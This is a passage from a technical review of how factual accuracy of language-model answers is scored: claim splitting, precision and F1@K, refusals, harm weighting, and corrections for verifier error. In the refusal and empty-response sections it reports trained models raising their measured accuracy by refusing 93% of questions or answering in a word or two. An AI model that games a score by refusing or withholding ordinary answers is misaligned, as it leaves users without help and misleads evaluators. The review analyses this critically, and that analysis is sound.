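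One study measured a verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident about statements containing one piece of information, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about statements containing four. Confidence correlated closely with accuracy across the study's tests (0.88).

Lu and colleagues used this to train DyDecomp, the splitter that produced the fewest claims in Magomere and colleagues' comparison. At each step, it either splits a claim in two or leaves it alone, and its reward is the resulting change in the verifier's confidence. On PerplexityAI's two-piece and four-piece statements, accuracy averaged 12 percentage points higher with DyDecomp than with four fixed splitting prompts.

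On ChatGPT's four-piece statements, it was the least accurate method. With retrieved passages, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 81 to 89% for the fixed prompts, yet the verifier's confidence was higher than with any fixed prompt. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a verifier too weak for ChatGPT's harder claims.

Compounding may be another reason, because a statement passed only if every part did. Without retrieved passages, several of the fixed prompts scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-piece statements and 39.2% on PerplexityAI's. Such different prompts are unlikely to tie by accident. The verifier was probably rejecting every statement, which would make these figures the shares of false statements in the two sets. A splitter that makes fewer claims lets more statements pass, which raises accuracy when most statements are true and lowers it when most are false. The 12-point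 gain may therefore be partly due to the mix of true and false statements in the test.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

A fair comparison also has to give both kinds of judge equally careful instructions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four prompts with the same inputs and a similar level of detail. Each prompt told a language model to compare an answer with a reference answer and label the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported, all in a single call. One prompt told the judge to split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. A *holistic* prompt told it to assess the whole answer against a list of criteria. A third told it to split the reference and check whether the answer covered each part, and a fourth combined both kinds of splitting.

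Zhang built 400 test answers from each of three question sets. Half of the answers in each set were exact copies of the reference answer, and nearly every judge accepted them. In ASQA, whose questions have several possible readings, the rest covered only some of those readings. In QAMPARI, whose questions call for lists, the rest gave only the first half of the list. In TruthfulQA, the rest were popular misconceptions. An incomplete answer counted as partially supported even if everything in it was right.

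The differences were largest on ASQA:

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 and added that work on the arch began in 1928. The test answer gave only the 1923 date. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the answer supported when it split the answer, but it caught the missing 1928 date when it split the reference or used the holistic prompt. GPT-4.1 identified only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

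Splitting the reference used 28 to 29% more tokens than the holistic prompt on ASQA. On QAMPARI, it used at least 63% more for almost no gain in accuracy, because the holistic prompt was already right more than 99% of the time. Splitting the answer was again the least accurate of the three methods on QAMPARI, at 93 to 98%.

On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer worked slightly better than the holistic prompt for all four judges tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference was statistically significant for two of them, at about 3 points each. Checking claim by claim may help here because the judge had to spot a contradiction.

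The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the splitting prompt did not, so Zhang tried a splitting prompt that did on 50 ASQA answers. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78%, compared with 88 to 94% for three holistic prompts. In another test, Zhang kept the holistic instructions but made the judge fill in the claim lists from the splitting prompt. The judge's accuracy fell to 80%, close to that of splitting. Much of the gap may therefore arise because the claim lists have no place to record what an answer leaves out, though 50 answers are too few to settle this.

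The ranking reversed when Zhang personally labelled 60 of the answers. These labels differed from the constructed ones on nine ASQA answers, all of which were incomplete but which Zhang considered supported. One gave the correct ratification date of the Thirteenth Amendment but omitted the date Congress passed it.

| Labels used | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
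| Constructed | 48 to 53 right | 50 to 55 right | 55 to 59 right |
| Zhang's own | 54 to 55 right | 52 to 53 right | 50 to 52 right |

The ranges cover three judges, and for each judge, splitting the answer and the holistic prompt differed by only one or two answers. The only annotator may have known what the judges had decided. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that splitting is more accurate, but it shows that the better method depends on whether a correct but incomplete answer should pass. Factual precision ignores omissions, so its standard is closer to Zhang's own labels than to the constructed ones.

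### When to split, and finding the error

Splitting is most likely to improve a verdict when the text has several sentences, the verifier has trouble checking it as a whole, and the evaluator can find good evidence for each part. Even then, pieces about the size of a sentence may work better than the smallest possible claims. Splitting a single sentence helps little when a capable verifier already has the right document. If the verdict should cover omissions, it is better to split the reference than the response.

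Splitting can still be worth the extra work when it doesn't make the verdict more accurate, because it shows where the error is. An editor correcting the Curie sentence, for example, needs to know that only the prize in medicine is wrong.

Locating an error is harder than detecting one. In the five-part example with one false part, the verifier rejects the statement 96% of the time but flags the false part alone only 77% of the time. In another 18% of cases it flags the false part along with at least one true part, and in 1% it flags only true parts. An evaluator can save money by checking whole sentences first and splitting only those that fail, but then a false part in a sentence that passes is never checked separately.

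## How claim verdicts become one score

Once a verifier has labelled every claim in a response, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. The arithmetic is easy, but there are different ways to do it, and two evaluators with identical verdicts can rank the same two systems in opposite orders if they choose different methods. The examples here assume that every verdict is right, although in practice verifier mistakes affect all of these scores.

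### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

Factual precision is P = S / T, where T is the number of claims in a response and S the number that the evidence supports. It ignores omissions, so Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, added a recall term. Recall would normally be the share of the facts belonging in a good answer that the response includes, but nobody has a list of those facts for an open-ended prompt. Their substitute is a fixed number K of supported claims that counts as enough:

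R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a response needs both to score well. If S is 0, the fraction becomes 0/0, and evaluators set the score to 0. (The formulas that Song and colleagues printed for VeriScore divide by the number of claims twice, which would give a response with 8 of 10 claims supported a precision of 0.08. Their text describes S as a count, so this is evidently a slip.)

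Suppose response A makes ten claims, of which eight are supported, and response B makes four, all supported.

| | Precision | F1@10 | F1@5 | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 of 10 supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B: 4 of 4 supported | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With K at 10, B's recall is only 0.4, and A wins easily. With K at 5, A has full recall and B has 0.8, so A's higher recall offsets B's higher precision and they tie. With K at 4, both have full recall, and B wins because its precision is higher.

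Substituting for P and R_K simplifies the formula to 2S / (T + K) when S is at most K, and 2S / (T + S) when S is larger. When S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. A high K therefore encourages guessing. With K at 10, A scores 0.80, so adding a claim that is only 41% likely to be supported would raise its expected score. With K at 5, A already has full recall, and a new claim would have to be about 81% likely to be supported.

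Precision alone can mislead, because deleting doubtful claims raises it. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites a response by correcting its false claims and removing those it cannot verify. A careless rewrite could also drop most of the supported claims and still reach 100% precision. The paper reports recall at K and F1@K alongside precision, which would show that loss.

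### Averaging over responses or over claims

A score for a whole system has to combine many responses. Averaging the precision of A and B, with each response weighted equally, gives (0.80 + 1.00) / 2, or 0.90. Pooling their claims gives 12 supported out of 14, or 0.86. The pooled score is lower because each claim has equal weight, so A, with 10 claims to B's 4, counts two and a half times as much as B.

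FActScore and VeriScore average the scores of individual responses. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) averages precision over prompts but pools claims to calculate how many the evidence contradicts.

The difference can be much larger than in the two-response example. Amatya and colleagues had an untrained Llama model write about each of 490 people, and its precision averaged 35.1%. The claim counts they publish give a pooled share of about 43.5%. Long responses were apparently more accurate than short ones, perhaps because the model wrote more about people it had more information on. Responses with no claims also lower the average but don't affect the pooled share.

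The choice between averaging and pooling also affects the ranking. FLAME, one of the five training methods compared, averaged 33.8%, slightly below the untrained model, but its pooled share of about 45% was slightly above the untrained model's. The gap in averages was not statistically significant, so neither ranking means much, but a developer could truthfully report either one.

Pooling can also make a result look more certain than it is. The 490 biographies contain about 13,500 claims, but claims in the same response tend to be right or wrong together. An error margin that treats them as 13,500 independent observations would be too narrow.

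Reported F1 scores can look wrong because evaluators usually calculate F1 for each response and then average, which gives a different result from combining the average precision with the average recall. For biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, Jafari and colleagues list a precision of 8.0%, a recall of 5.0% and an F1 of 4.0%, although the harmonic mean of 8.0 and 5.0 is 6.2. The F1 can be this low if some responses have reasonable precision and almost no recall, or the reverse, because each of these gets an F1 near 0.

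### The chance of an error somewhere in the response

Precision doesn't tell a reader how likely a response is to be free of errors. If errors are independent and each of a response's n claims is right with probability p, the response-level error rate is

1 − pⁿ

At a precision of 98%, the share of 50-claim responses with at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, if errors are independent. The share is 18% for responses of 10 claims and 87% for responses of 100. To keep it at 5% with 50 claims, a model would need a precision of about 99.9%.

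Fewer responses contain an error if errors cluster. At 98% precision, 50-claim responses contain one false claim on average, however the errors are distributed. The share of responses that are faulty is this average divided by the average number of errors per faulty response. If errors are independent, faulty responses have 1.57 errors on average, so 64% of responses are faulty (1 / 1.57). If faulty responses had five errors each, only 20% of responses would be faulty.

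A precision of 98% is compatible with very different response-level error rates. If false claims are clustered as much as possible, 2% of responses are entirely false and the rest have no false claims. At the opposite extreme, every response contains exactly one false claim, and the response-level error rate is 100%.

Differences in prompt difficulty are enough to make errors cluster noticeably. Suppose a model's claims are 99.5% accurate on half of its prompts and 96.5% accurate on the rest, with independent errors within each response. Overall precision is still 98%, but the share of responses with at least one error is 53%, compared with 64% if accuracy were the same on every prompt. How much real errors cluster depends on the model and the subject, so an evaluator should count faulty responses directly instead of calculating their number from precision.

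Like precision, this measure favours short responses. In the example of A and B, it passes B and fails A, even though A contains twice as many supported claims.

### Responses with no claims

Sometimes a splitter finds nothing to check, because the response is a single word, an opinion or a question back to the user. Precision is then 0/0. An evaluator can score the response as 0 or leave it out of the average.

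How responses with no claims are scored can greatly change a model's result. Amatya and colleagues found this when they tested FAITH, a method that tells a model whether it is likely to know the answer to each question. They trained the model as FAITH's developers prescribe, on the short reference answers in question-answering datasets, and it learned to answer almost everything in a word or two. They then tested it on Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual instructions that mostly call for long answers. FAITH's precision was 0.101 when responses with no claims were scored as 0, and 0.781 when they were excluded. The other models' precision ranged from 0.58 to 0.62 when such responses were scored as 0.

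The two figures imply that only about 32 of FAITH's 248 responses contained any claim. The higher figure measures the accuracy of those 32 and excludes the other 216. The lower one counts a response with no claims as if everything in it were false. Neither figure is a good summary unless the number of responses without claims is reported with it.

F1@K is much less sensitive to whether empty responses are included. FAITH's F1@19 was 0.012 with them, and excluding them would raise it only to about 0.09, because the remaining responses made so few claims. The response-level error rate has the opposite problem to precision. It counts a response with no claims as error-free, so a model that made no claims would have an error rate of zero.

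Some formulas avoid the division by zero. FactGRPO, another of the five methods, uses S / (1 + T) as part of its training reward, so an empty response scores 0. The added 1 favours longer responses. Four supported claims out of four give 0.80 and eight out of eight give 0.89, although precision is 100% in both cases.

### Refusals

A refusal usually contains no claims, but evaluators often treat refusals separately. FActScore leaves them out of the average. Amatya and colleagues show the effect of excluding refusals using KnowRL, a training method, and SimpleQA, a test of short questions that each have one right answer. KnowRL's developers had reported that the method raised SimpleQA accuracy from 1.92% to 4.56%, not counting refusals. Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise on 500 of the questions.

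| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on questions attempted | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Accuracy on all 500 questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The improved score comes from two correct answers in 35 attempts, compared with nine in 449. Counting refusals as errors reverses the result, but it also gives a model that admits it doesn't know a date the same score as one that makes a date up.

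A third option is to give refusals partial credit. KnowRL does this in its training reward, where a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 1 and a refusal earns 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, attempting an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more when p is below 2/3. If a refusal earned nothing, the threshold would be 1/3. The credit for refusing should therefore depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which varies between uses.

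With long responses, evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A response may open with "I have never heard of this person" and then give several true statements about the person's profession. One evaluator could exclude this response as a refusal, while another could give it perfect precision.

### Where K comes from

Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also use a median. This keeps K near the number of claims in a typical response, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models the evaluator included.

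To measure the effect, Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies using values of K from five different pools of models. Each column in the table contains one set of responses and one set of verdicts.

| Pool that set K | K | Untrained model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, five of them versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
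| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six runs from an earlier round | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One model alone | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score falls by a quarter from the top row to the bottom. FAITH's one-word answers pulled the median down, which is why K is so low in the first row and every model's recall is higher there. K changed the scores a lot without changing the order of the models. A and B reversed order because one was much longer and the shorter one was more precise, whereas the models here, apart from FAITH, wrote responses of broadly similar length.

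A small change in K can still affect a study's conclusions. Adding one more training run to the pool raised the median number of claims from 20 to 23 for biographies and from 19 to 21 for Alpaca-Fact, which lowered scores by 0.01 to 0.02. After off-topic claims were removed, FactGRPO had shown a statistically significant gain of 0.017 on biographies, but the gain was no longer significant with the new K. Amatya and colleagues kept K at 20 and 19 so that one run would not alter every other result.

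Fixing K in advance makes scores comparable between studies, but K has to suit the number of claims in the responses. FactAlign, another method in the comparison, uses F1@100. When Amatya and colleagues tested its published model, responses averaged about 45 claims. A response of that length would score only 0.62 even if every claim were supported. FactAlign raised precision by 5.5 points, from 0.675 to 0.730, but raised F1@100 by only 2.7 points, from 0.4145 to 0.4413. With K this high, the score depends heavily on how many supported claims a model writes.

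Jafari and colleagues object to basing K on model behaviour at all, because the right number of facts depends on the question and how much detail the user wants. A question about someone's birth date may need one claim, while a request for a full biography may need 40, so no single K suits both. Recall at K also depends only on how many claims are supported, not on which ones. A biography of Marie Curie with 20 supported claims about her childhood would have full recall at K = 20 even if it never mentioned radioactivity.

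### Importance-aware recall

Jafari and colleagues replace K with a list of facts that a good response should include. Their program retrieves documents for the prompt, and a language model extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it answers the prompt, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The importance of fact k is

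imp(k) = α × relevance + β × salience

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Both are 1 in the main version. The weighted recall is

(total importance of the facts that the response covers) / (total importance of all the facts on the list)

Suppose the list for Marie Curie has three facts. Her two Nobel Prizes are rated 5 for relevance and 5 for salience, which gives an importance of 2. Her birth in Warsaw is rated 4 and 3, for an importance of 1.25, and her father's work as a teacher is rated 2 and 2, for 0.5. A response that omits only the prizes has an ordinary recall of 2/3, or 67%. Its weighted recall is 1.75 / 3.75, or 47%.

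This is closer to what recall should measure. However, the ratings come from a language model, unlike the weights in the pyramid method, and Jafari and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human judgements of importance.

They compared the combined weights with relevance alone and salience alone. When they kept only the top-ranked fact for each prompt, models were often less likely to cover the fact ranked first by relevance alone than the one ranked first by the combined weights. With the full list, relevance alone gave about the same recall as the combination, and salience alone gave lower recall. They prefer the combination partly because it gives the most consistently high recall across models and datasets. This is weak support, because weights that favour facts models already tend to mention will raise recall whether or not those facts matter most.

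The relevance and salience ratings may also overlap more than the formula allows for. The judge's prompt defines salience as how important a sentence is for answering the query, compared with the other sentences. That is hard to separate from relevance, and if the judge treated the two as the same, the score would count one rating twice.

The lists themselves may also be flawed. The best of six models covered only 10.9% of the facts on the biography lists, which averaged 11.4 facts, so its typical response contained about one of them. It would be surprising if a model omitted ten of the eleven most useful facts about a person. The extraction prompt asks for specific facts and "something unusual about the topic", which probably fills the lists with details that many good biographies would skip. Weighting can reduce the influence of these details, but it can't add important facts that are missing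 from a list.

### Weighting claims by the harm they could do

VetScore weights the claims a response makes, so it changes precision rather than recall. Kartáč and colleagues use a language model to rate each claim from 1 to 5 by how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. A rating of 5 means direct harm to the patient, 4 means the wrong treatment, 3 means poorer care, 2 means a false belief that doesn't change what the vet does, and 1 means no clinical consequence.

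The rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is correct, but it can depend on the claims around it. "The maximum dose tested was 8 mg/kg" gets a 1 on its own because it only describes a study. It gets a 4 when it appears with the claim that no dose caused adverse effects, because a vet could then take 8 mg/kg as a safe limit.

Let w be a claim's harm rating and v be 1 if the cited excerpts support it and 0 if they do not. The score of a passage is

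1 − Σ wᵖ(1 − v) / Σ wᵖ

where both sums run over its claims. This p is an exponent, not a probability. Kartáč and colleagues set it to 2.426 so that, in a passage with equal numbers of claims at each level, the claims at level 5 carry half of the total weight. From level 1 to level 5, the weights come to about 1, 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6.

For example, a passage might contain a drug dose (level 5), a response rate (3), an explanation of how the drug works (2) and the name of a statistical test (1). If only one of the four is unsupported, ordinary precision is 75%, whichever one it is. VetScore is 1 − 49.6 / 70.4, or 30%, if the dose is unsupported, but 99% if the name of the test is.

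Kartáč and colleagues also calculate an absolute score, Σ wᵖ(1 − v), which adds up the unsupported harm without dividing by the total. Because it grows with the number of unsupported claims, it suits a reviewer who wants to find the most dangerous passages first, but it is less suitable for comparing systems whose responses differ in length.

The validation was much more thorough than for importance-aware recall. Eighteen annotators, six of them practising vets and the rest veterinary students or recent graduates, judged 4,986 claims from the answers of six models, with three people rating each claim. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62 on whether the excerpts supported a claim and 0.46 on how harmful it could be, both below the 0.67 that Nenkova and Passonneau treated as good. Some annotators consistently rated harm more strictly than others, so the team used a statistical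 model to correct for this before combining the ratings.

The best language model's harm ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with these combined ratings, where 1 means the same order. Kartáč and colleagues then tested whether weighting brought the final score closer to one calculated from the experts' ratings. The figures below are rank correlations for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most accurate judge of whether claims were supported.

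| Type of score | With harm weights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 0.740 | 0.666 |
| Share, for each passage | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| Share, for each response | 0.772 | 0.788 |

Weighting helped the absolute score and slightly hurt the other two. Across all nine judge models, it raised the correlation for the absolute score and made little difference to the share for each passage. The effect on the share was probably small partly because passages averaged only about four claims. If the excerpts support every claim in a passage, or none of them, the share is 1 or 0 whatever the weights are. An evaluator who wants a share therefore loses little by leaving out the weights.

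The experts' score in this comparison came from applying the same formula to their ratings. The correlations therefore show how well a language model reproduces the experts' ratings but cannot show whether 2.426 is the right exponent. Testing the exponent would require experts to judge the overall risk of whole passages, which Kartáč and colleagues considered too complex.

The exponent affects the score considerably. In the passage with the unsupported dose, an exponent of 1 would give a score of 55% instead of 30%. The ratings also affect the score, and the language models used level 5 less than they should have, most often choosing 4. If the judge rated the dose 4 instead of 5, the score would rise from 30% to 42%, even though neither the passage nor the excerpts had changed.

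## How verifier errors distort the score and how to correct for them

Checking more claims doesn't correct the score for a verifier's mistakes, because a verifier that tends to accept false claims will accept them at the same rate in a large sample as in a small one. But if people label some of the claims by hand, an evaluator can estimate the verifier's error rate and adjust the score.

### From true precision to the observed score

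Call a claim true if a careful person with the same evidence would accept it, and let θ be the share of a system's claims that are true. A verifier's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of true claims it accepts. Its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of false claims it rejects. The claims it accepts are a mixture of true ones and false ones that got through, so the observed score is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

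A lenient verifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 gives a system with a true precision of 0.90 a score of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885. A system with a true precision of 0.80 gets 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. The verifier's errors lower the first score and raise the second, which shrinks the gap between the systems from 10 points to 6.5.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

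p = (1 − q₀) + θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The quantity in the last bracket is Youden's J. It is 0.65 here, so measured differences in precision are 65% as large as the real ones. A system that got everything wrong would still score 0.30, and a perfect one would score 0.95. The lenient verifier overstates precision below about 0.86 and understates it above that.

A strict verifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 scores the better system at 0.775, which is 12.5 points too low. The lenient verifier was only 1.5 points off, but the strict one is better at telling systems apart because its J is higher, at 0.75. Anyone who compared the strict verifier's 0.775 for the better system with the lenient verifier's 0.82 for the weaker one would rank the systems in the wrong order.

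A checker can miss many of a very accurate system's false claims and still report a low error rate. OpenAI reported that 1.0% of claims by gpt-5-thinking with browsing were wrong, which implies that the checker rejected at most about 1% of true claims. But this figure gives almost no information about specificity, the share of false claims that the checker rejects. A checker that never rejected a true claim but missed half of the false ones would report 1.0% for a system whose real rate was 2.0%.

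### Errors that cancel

The 2023 FActScore study contains an early example of a verifier that was more accurate than another on single claims but less accurate on the total. Min and colleagues compared automatic verifiers with their human labels. One verifier used ChatGPT to judge whether a claim was true, given passages from Wikipedia. Another used a small LLaMA model in the same way and added a second test, which hid each word of the claim in turn and measured how well a model that draws on reference text could predict it. Only claims that passed both tests counted as true.

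| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score from ChatGPT verifier | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Score from LLaMA verifier | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT verifier's F1 on single claims | 0.875 | 0.802 | 0.658 |
| LLaMA verifier's F1 on single claims | 0.832 | 0.705 | 0.533 |

The columns are the systems that wrote the biographies, and F1 measures how well a verifier picked out the unsupported claims. The ChatGPT verifier had a higher F1 for all three systems, but the LLaMA verifier's total was closer to the human total for two of them.

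Working backwards from the figures for ChatGPT's biographies shows roughly what happened. In every 100 claims, the ChatGPT verifier wrongly accepted about 11 and wrongly rejected about 4, which left the score 7 points too high. The LLaMA verifier wrongly accepted about 12 and wrongly rejected about 12. It misjudged 24 claims to the other's 15, and its total was almost exactly right. (These counts are approximate because F1 pools all claims while FActScore averages over responses.)

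Whether a verifier's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out depends on the system being scored. PerplexityAI's answers contained fewer false claims for the LLaMA verifier to wrongly accept and more true claims for it to wrongly reject, and its score came out 10 points too low.

The LLaMA model without the word test scored ChatGPT at 75.4%, 17 points too high, and PerplexityAI at 71.6%, which was almost exactly right. Its score rose from InstructGPT to ChatGPT but fell from ChatGPT to PerplexityAI, although true precision rose both times. No single pair of error rates can produce that pattern, so the verifier's error rates must have depended on which system's text it was checking. Error rates measured on one system's text may therefore not hold for another's.

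### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the formula for p can be solved for θ. Epidemiologists have done this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction for scores that a language model assigns. Applied to claims, it has four steps:

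1. Run the verifier on all of the system's claims and record the share it accepts, p.
2. Have people label a separate *calibration set* of claims as true or false.
3. Run the verifier on the calibration set. The share of true claims it accepts estimates q₁, and the share of false claims it rejects estimates q₀.
4. Compute θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The correction changes the lenient verifier's score from 0.885 to 0.585 / 0.65 = 0.90 and the strict verifier's score from 0.775 to 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.90.

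The calibration set has to contain enough claims of both types, because each error rate comes from only one of them. With n claims to score, m₁ true calibration claims and m₀ false ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the lenient verifier gives 3,000 claims a raw score of 0.885. If the claims are independent, that score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points. Correcting the score using 100 claims labelled true and 100 labelled false widens the margin to 6.3 points. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating sensitivity, the rate at which the verifier accepts true claims, because 90% of the system's claims are true and a small error in that rate has a large effect on the corrected score. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 152 to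 true claims and 48 to false ones, reducing the margin to 5.5 points. Nobody knows which claims are true before labelling them, so an evaluator has to label a small pilot set first and may have to search for false claims.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses. They used GPT-4.1 mini to predict the users' choices and estimated how often each of six models would win. The raw estimates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. Its 95% intervals contained the right value in 95 to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

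If people checked 200 randomly chosen claims from the system themselves, the margin would be 4.2 points, narrower than the 5.5 from using the same number of labels to correct 3,000 automatic verdicts. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for how accurate a verifier must be before correction gives the narrower margin. A verifier with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right about 93% of the time if the system's precision is 0.90, and about 98% of the time if it is 0.98. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Correction can still save labour if one calibration set is used for many systems, but only if the verifier's error rates are the same for all of them.

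### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the labels differently. People label a random sample of the system's own claims, and the evaluator measures how far the verifier's average on that sample is from theirs. The evaluator then adds this difference to the verifier's score on the unlabelled claims:

θ = p(unlabelled) + [ share true in the sample − share accepted in the sample ]

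Suppose people find that 176 of 200 sampled claims are true (0.88), and the lenient verifier accepts 174 of the same 200 (0.87). If it accepts 0.885 of the other 3,000 claims, the corrected estimate adds the 0.01 difference to 0.885, giving 0.895. This method doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity separately or dividing by J.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and decides how much weight to give the verifier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

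θ = (share true in the sample) + λ[ p(unlabelled) − p(sample) ]

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the verifier. The best value is approximately θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.57 for the lenient verifier and a system with a precision of 0.90. The estimate is then 0.88 + 0.57 × 0.015, or about 0.889. The verifier accepted a slightly smaller share of claims in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average, so the method raises the human figure slightly. A verifier that was no better than chance would get a weight of 0, leaving the human figure unchanged.

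These are the margins for that system with 200 human labels, assuming that claims are independent:

| Method | Claims people must label | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checking only | Random sample from this system | 4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | True and false claims, possibly from other systems | 5.5 points |
| PPI++ | Random sample from this system | 3.4 points |

PPI++ does best here, but it needs new labels for every system. Lee and colleagues show what happens when the labelled claims have a different true precision from the ones being scored. Suppose the labels come from the weaker system, which has a true precision of 0.80 and an observed score of 0.82. The original prediction-powered inference would subtract 0.02 from the better system's 0.885 and report 0.865, which is 3.5 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give the correct 0.90, because it depends on the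 verifier's error rates on true and false claims, not on their proportions in the calibration set.

### When the error rates come from other text

That advantage disappears if the verifier makes different mistakes on different systems. If an evaluator estimates the error rates on system B and applies them to system A, the bias in A's corrected score is

[ θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀ ] / J

where θ is A's true precision, each Δ is the verifier's rate on A minus its rate on B, and J is for B. Suppose the lenient verifier accepts 90% of A's true claims instead of 95%, perhaps because A words them unusually. With a true precision of 0.90, A's observed score is 0.84. The correction turns this into 0.83, slightly further from the truth than the raw score.

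Fiedler found a much worse case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions with written reasoning. Mistral Large, the judge, read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's, and it was poor at rejecting wrong responses from either model. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

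| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with Qwen's error rates made the mistake larger. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead by 10 points.

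The mathematics questions are in some ways more worrying, because there was less warning. The two models were 0.3 points apart, and the difference between the judge's J for each was within sampling error. The correction with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. The judge assessed whole responses here, but the same formulas apply to individual claims.

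Impossible values sometimes reveal a bad calibration set. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a result above 1 whenever the observed score exceeds the estimated sensitivity. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven judges each chose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. Correcting each judge's overall accuracy and its accuracy on four types of error gave 35 values, of which 30 were above 1. For 28 of those, the entire 95% interval was above 1. The correction raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on answers that omitted an essential condition from 0.95 to 1.74.

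Li and colleagues attribute the impossible values to their error rates, which they estimated on the full set of questions but applied to easier groups. That explains many of the 30 values, but not the five that are overall accuracies on the full set. The formula was probably unsuitable for those five. The two rates entered into it appear to be a judge's accuracy when the correct answer came first and when it came second, and overall accuracy is the average of the two. Correcting that average with the formula gives exactly 1 if the rates are equal, and more than 1 if the rate used as specificity is higher, however poor the judge is.

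In claim checking, calibration items could easily be harder than the claims being scored, because people who build test sets for verifiers like to include tricky claims. Suppose the lenient verifier accepts 95% of true claims in such a set but 98% in ordinary biographies. A system with a precision of 0.99 would get an observed score of 0.973 and a corrected score of 1.04. Rounding this down to 1 would produce a plausible score but hide the evidence that the calibration set was unsuitable.

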